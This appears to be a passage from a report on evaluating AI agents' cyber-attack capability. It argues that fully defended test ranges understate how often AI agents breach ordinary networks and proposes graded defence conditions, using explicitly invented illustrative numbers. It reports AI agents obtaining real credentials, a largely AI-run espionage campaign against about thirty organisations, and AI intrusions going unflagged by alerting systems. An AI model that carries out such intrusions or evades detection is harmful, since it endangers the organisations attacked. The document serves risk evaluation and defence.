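OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol is close to a real counterexample. It failed every attempt at Zero Energy, which falls short of fully configured because nobody there responds to alerts. Yet in July, an agent running on the same model obtained a production server's temporary credentials at Hugging Face. The comparison is imperfect because that agent was one of hundreds that shared what they stole, and some of the others ran on another model that got further. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?*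 (2026) also notes that, according to AISI, Sol might have solved Zero Energy with more time or different prompting. Still, anyone who concluded from those failures that Sol couldn't reach a real company's production systems would have been wrong.

Hugging Face was not an isolated case. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during security tests over the summer, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials.

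### What evaluators have said

AISI has mostly warned about the opposite error, that ranges without defenders are easier than real networks. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* also gave a practical reason for adding defences: undefended ranges would soon be so easy that they could not distinguish between the best models. Mythos Preview had already completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. The Decoder reports that a later version of the model also solved Cooling Tower, AISI's simulation of an industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts. A range designed to distinguish between the best models has to be hard but doesn't have to resemble an average company.

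According to Thesis9, AISI wants people to read the Zero Energy results as "a floor, not a ceiling". This makes sense for the two models that solved the range. But for a model that fails, the floor is zero, which doesn't help estimate its chances elsewhere.

OpenAI defines its top cybersecurity risk tier, "Critical", by what a model can do against hardened targets. A model qualifies if it can either find and develop working exploits for previously unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack "against hardened targets given only a high level desired goal". A model that can do neither but can get into most ordinary companies would fall below the threshold. The threshold is reasonable for a top tier, but a rating below "Critical" doesn't mean a model is safe for the average company.

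*PACEbench* (2025) criticises the "assumption of guilt" in tests that give an AI agent a target already known to be vulnerable, and asks for realistic distributions of vulnerabilities instead. The paper is about software flaws, but the same reasoning applies to security settings. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026), a review, warns that measures of capability don't estimate the real-world risk from autonomous attacks. Prinos and Brush argue that no single configuration is best for every company, because each has to tune its tools to its own business. If they are right, "fully configured" means something different at each company.

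The claim that a fully configured range understates the risk from AI-driven intrusions is an inference from the breach evidence and does not appear in any of these works. The calculations and most of the test design that follow are also inferences from that evidence.

### An example with four kinds of network

Every number in this table is invented.

| State of the defences | Share of networks | AI agent's success rate | Contribution to the average |
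|---|---|---|---|
| No endpoint agent on a machine the intruder needs | 30% | 80% | 24 points |
| Endpoint agents in place, alerts unread | 20% | 70% | 14 points |
| Detect-only mode, alerts read | 20% | 40% | 8 points |
| Fully configured | 30% | 10% | 3 points |
| All networks | 100% | 49% | |

A fully configured range would measure an attack success rate of 10%, about a fifth of the true average. The success rate is higher with unread alerts than in detect-only mode because an AI agent can retry after a block that nobody investigates, while an analyst who sees a detect-only alert can end the intrusion. If analysts respond as slowly as Capita's did, the success rate could be higher in detect-only mode.

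The average also barely depends on the result in the range. If better software cut the success rate on fully configured networks from 10% to zero, the average across all networks would fall only to 46%, even though an AI agent would fail every run in the range.

Different shares change the average a great deal:

| Invented mix of networks | No agent where needed | Alerts unread | Detect-only, alerts read | Fully configured | Average success |
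|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful sector | 5% | 10% | 15% | 70% | 24% |
| Original example | 30% | 20% | 20% | 30% | 49% |
| Neglected sector | 50% | 30% | 10% | 10% | 66% |

Even in the careful sector, the average is more than twice the figure the range would produce. For the average to fall to 20%, about 82% of networks would have to be fully configured, with the other three kinds in their original proportions to one another.

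The real shares are unknown and can't be estimated from breach reports. Breached networks are a biased sample, as the calculation with Sophos's 29% showed, and the responders give no rate for detect-only settings. The categories also overlap. The Irish health service had all of these defects at once, so it could go in any of the first three rows.

A regulator could collect better data by inspecting the settings of randomly chosen organisations, and 400 inspections would be enough to estimate a 30% share to within about 5 percentage points. Companies that sell endpoint agents may already hold much of this data, because their central servers manage customers' settings. They could publish how many customers have each rule in block mode, though the figures would leave out organisations that haven't bought an agent.

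### When one success is enough

A criminal who wants money and doesn't care which company it comes from can attack many companies. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Networks tried | Chance of at least one success at 10% each | At 49% each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 49% |
| 3 | 27% | 87% |
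| 10 | 65% | 99.9% |
| 30 | 96% | Almost 100% |

Thirty targets is a realistic number. The espionage campaign run largely by Claude attacked around thirty organisations at the same time, according to a report by Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. They expect AI agents to be able to pursue thousands of targets, with an attack tailored to each. The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) calls it highly likely that AI will increase the speed, scale and efficiency of attacks.

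An evaluator who used the range's 10% success rate would correctly conclude that an AI agent with thirty targets will get into at least one, but would badly underestimate the number of victims. Out of 1,000 networks, the agent would break into about 490, compared with the 100 that the range implies.

The range misleads most when the AI agent never succeeds on it. The evaluator would then predict no victims, even if the agent attacked thousands of networks. But if the agent fails only against fully configured networks, its average success rate in the example is 46%, and it has a 95% chance of breaking into at least one network in five tries.

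Real attempts aren't independent. Mittelsteadt and colleagues note that a worm repeats the same steps everywhere, so a single patch or signature can stop every copy. They think AI agents that adapt at each step will avoid this problem, but that is probably only partly true, since copies of one model share its weaknesses. In the extreme case, every network in the same row of the first table would give the same result, so trying many networks would amount to trying each of the four kinds once. The intruder's chance of success would still be at least 80%, because some of the networks lack a security agent where it is needed.

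Failed attempts are also cheap. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy was $168. At that price, a success would cost an average of $1,680 if one attempt in ten succeeded, and about $340 at the 49% rate. Failed runs may cost more than successful ones, because an AI agent can keep going until its budget runs out, but the cost per success would still be small for a ransomware crew.

None of this helps an intruder who wants one particular company's secrets, because the 49% then reflects only uncertainty about which kind of network that company has.

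### Ranges with no defences

Removing the defences from a range would make it overstate the attacker's success rate instead of understating it. In the example, an undefended range would give a success rate of at least 80%, since it is no harder to attack than a network with a missing agent. That is at least 31 points above the average, while the fully configured range is 39 points below it. Much of the published evidence from AISI's ranges before Zero Energy has this upward bias, so some of the errors in the evidence so far lead to too much concern.

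A range and a company can also differ in size, not just in which defences are missing. Thesis9 points out that a small range has fewer ways in but also less to navigate. An AI agent might get lost in a neglected network of 5,000 machines, even if it could take over any one of them.

### Important targets

An average across all networks gives a dental practice the same weight as a power company. If the organisations where a breach would do the most harm also have the best defences, a well-defended range might be a better guide to the risk of serious harm than one built to match the average.

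Weighting by harm changes the answer. If a break-in does 1 unit of harm at each of 95 ordinary networks from the original example, and 100 units at each of 5 critical networks from the careful sector, one attempt on each network would cause an expected 47 units of harm across the ordinary networks and 120 across the critical ones. An evaluator with limited time should therefore put more effort into accurately estimating the 24% chance that an attempt succeeds at a critical network than the 49% chance at an ordinary one.

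However, the fully configured range still underestimates the harm. Using its 10% for all 100 networks would give about 60 units of harm instead of 167, so the underestimate shrinks from about fivefold to nearly threefold. Even if all five critical organisations were fully configured, the expected harm would be about 97 units, because the ordinary networks would still be weaker than the range.

Even critical organisations don't seem to have fully configured defences. Ireland's health service and the US federal agency that missed its alert were important targets, and CISA's red team took over the Windows network at every organisation in its published tests. The NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) warned that "tech on the cheap" has left UK organisations exposed, and its headline is about AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. After the Zero Energy result, the NCSC's *A major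 step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) said AI's progress changes the risk calculation for all organisations.

### What AI adds

An unskilled human may also be able to break into a badly defended network. If so, an AI agent's success there is weak evidence that AI has made the world more dangerous. This is probably the best reason to prefer a hard range, where an AI agent that succeeds could help a novice do what only experts could do before.

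The example can include this by assuming that an unskilled human with ordinary hacking tools has invented success rates of 60%, 40%, 10% and 0% in the four kinds of network. The human's average is 28%, so AI adds 21 points on average. It adds 20 points where the security agent is missing, 30 in each of the two middle rows, and 10 where everything is configured. With these numbers, the AI agent makes the most difference in networks whose defences partly work, which neither an undefended range nor a fully configured one represents.

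AI could also greatly increase the number of victims without being any better than the human at attacking a single network, because people have limited time. At the human's 28% success rate, a crew that can manage 20 targets a month would have five or six victims. AI agents that attacked 1,000 targets at the same rate would have 280. Testing one network at a time can't detect this increase, however realistic the defences are.

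There is little evidence yet on how much AI helps attackers in practice. Zorz notes that AISI didn't measure how much the models in the Zero Energy test could help a human attacker. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that incident reports rarely provide enough evidence to attribute a trend to AI with confidence. Martin adds that software makers had released patches at record rates in the months up to September 2026, but nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. Attackers may have been slow to adopt the new models. The lack of an observed rise is still a reason for caution, because if most networks were easy for AI agents to breach and many criminals had good agents, there should have been more victims by then.

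### Defenders who use AI to find their own mistakes

The same models can look for a company's misconfigurations before an intruder does. In AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*, staff spent two weeks using several models to test a staging copy of their own research platform. One model found a five-step attack that let an ordinary user reach other users' data. AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it. Finding it cost under £150 in model usage, and the whole project cost less than £1,000.

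Staff time was the larger expense. Of the three methods AISI tried, asking a model to review the source code was the easiest to start and produced the most "high" and "critical" warnings. But many of these were exaggerated or impossible to exploit, and experienced engineers had to sort through them, which made this the most labour-intensive method. A small company without such engineers would get the same warnings and have nobody to judge them.

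If audits like this moved half of the networks in each defective row of the example into the fully configured row, the AI agent's average success rate would fall from 49% to 29.5%, narrowing the gap between the range's figure and reality. This estimate is optimistic about unread alerts. A model can find a missing security agent or a detect-only rule, but discovering that nobody reads the alerts doesn't give staff time to read them. AI triage might help, and Mittelsteadt and colleagues recommend developing it.

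In AISI's exercise, a basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the AI agents' activity as a security event, while a more advanced one flagged some of it, including repeated attempts to obtain credentials. Both systems ran in the same environment against the same attacks, so how visible an AI intruder appears in a range could depend heavily on which system the range uses.

Attackers may get more out of AI than defenders for now. Martin reports that Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC technologist, thinks defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) describes a contest between AI agents in which defenders patched flaws in 54.3% of cases and attackers got in 28.3% of the time, but the defenders' advantage disappeared under operational constraints. Real companies always have such constraints, which are a large part of why they leave rules in detect-only mode.

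### A test under graded conditions

An evaluator doesn't have to choose one level of defence. The same network can run under several, with the success rate reported for each:

| Condition | Endpoint agents | Rules | Alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully configured | On every machine | Block | Acted on |
| Coverage gap | Missing from one machine | Block | Acted on |
| Detect-only | On every machine | Record only | Acted on |
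| Unread alerts | On every machine | Block | Ignored |
| Detect-only and unread | On every machine | Record only | Ignored |
| Undefended | None | None | None |

The second, third and fourth conditions each change one setting from the first, so a difference in results has one likely cause. The fifth changes two because blocking and responding can back each other up, so losing both, as the Irish health service did, could be disastrous even if losing either one might do little harm. In the coverage-gap condition, the designers should pick the unprotected machine at random for each run. If they chose it themselves, they might unintentionally build in a route for the attacker.

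Human analysts would be hard to use in such a test because they would learn the network and the attacker's habits after a few runs. A program could replace them, acting on a set share of alerts after a set delay. Evaluators could then test response rates between all alerts and none, including a one-in-four rate like Capita's. Small changes in the chance of catching an intruder at each action may matter a lot. In the earlier estimate based on Capita's figures, analysts had a 2.2% chance at each action and about a 36% chance over 20 actions. If the chance at each action rose to 5%, the chance over 20 actions would rise to 64%. Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite research suggesting that modest improvements in detection could sharply reduce attackers' success.

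Each condition needs many runs. If an AI agent succeeds in 4 of 10 runs, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 74%. Distinguishing a 40% rate from a 70% rate with reasonable confidence takes about 42 runs per condition. Evaluators could use fewer runs if they also recorded how far the agent got, as AISI did when it reported that Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones.

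The order of the runs matters too, because a commercial product can change its behaviour between them, as Defender did in Prinos and Brush's tests. Running the conditions in random order makes it harder to mistake such a change for an effect of the settings. Prinos and Brush recommend varying the product's level of automation, its exclusion lists and the account the intruder starts from. They also recommend reporting the vendor's automatic responses separately from the effects of the rules the operator chose.

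*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) already reports part of such a test. It ran an AI attacker on the same networks with and without AI defenders, and compared three ways of deploying the defenders: one on a machine at a bottleneck, one on every machine, or a single defender with full access to the network. On a 6-machine and a 30-machine network, the attacker captured every target when there was no defender and none against the most effective deployment. On a separate network that imitated a company's, the defender cut the number of compromised machines by only 45%. When a smaller model defended that network, the attacker compromised 11 of 13 machines, the same as with no defender.

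Those deployments differ in several ways at once, so we can't tell from the results which difference mattered. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues also see an advantage in using AI for both attack and defence, because the test stays hard as models improve. That helps with ranking attackers but makes the test less suitable for estimating risk, since a company that ignores its alerts doesn't become safer when a better model comes out.

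AISI plans a smaller step in the same direction. According to Thesis9, the next version of Zero Energy will test an attacker outside the network separately from one who already has a foothold. This would vary the attacker's starting point but leave the defences unchanged.

Evaluators would need to publish the range's defensive settings with the results. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) argues that the design, scoring and difficulty of such evaluations should be clear and ideally open to inspection. But if every detail of a range is public, a model trained on those details can get a misleadingly high score. Evaluators could avoid most of that problem by publishing the defensive settings and success rates while keeping the network's layout private.

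### What each test offers a decision-maker

Testing a model only against a fully configured range suits a company whose own defences are fully configured and that wants to know whether it is still exposed. It also suits a threshold like OpenAI's. It is a poor early warning for everyone else, because a model can get steadily better at attacking ordinary companies while still scoring zero on the range.

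If an evaluator instead tested a single typical condition, the result would depend on which condition they considered typical. If we rank the networks in the original example from best to worst defended, the midpoint falls exactly between detect-only mode and unread alerts. An evaluator could justify either choice, and would report 40% with one and 70% with the other.

Publishing the full set of success rates avoids that choice. A hospital or bank regulator could combine the rates with a survey of the settings used in its own sector. The results would also show which repairs lower the average success rate most. In the example, fully configuring every network that lacks a security agent where one is needed would cut the average by 21 percentage points, compared with 12 for the networks with unread alerts and 6 for those in detect-only mode.

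At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost per run, 42 runs of one condition would cost about $7,000 in model usage, whether the condition is typical or best-defended. All six conditions would cost about $42,000. If each of the 252 runs lasted the median 15.4 hours, they would take about 16 days on ten copies of the network. Software licences and staff would add to the cost. Prinos and Brush, for instance, had to release contained user accounts by hand between runs because Microsoft offered no automatic way to do it.

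Building the hardened network probably takes more work than weakening it. Thesis9 reports that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy. Weakening such a network afterwards mostly means removing an agent or changing a setting, so an evaluator who has built the best-defended condition can add the other five with fairly little extra work. An evaluator who starts with a typical network would save some of those five months, but would have to do the hardening later to find out how much good defences help.
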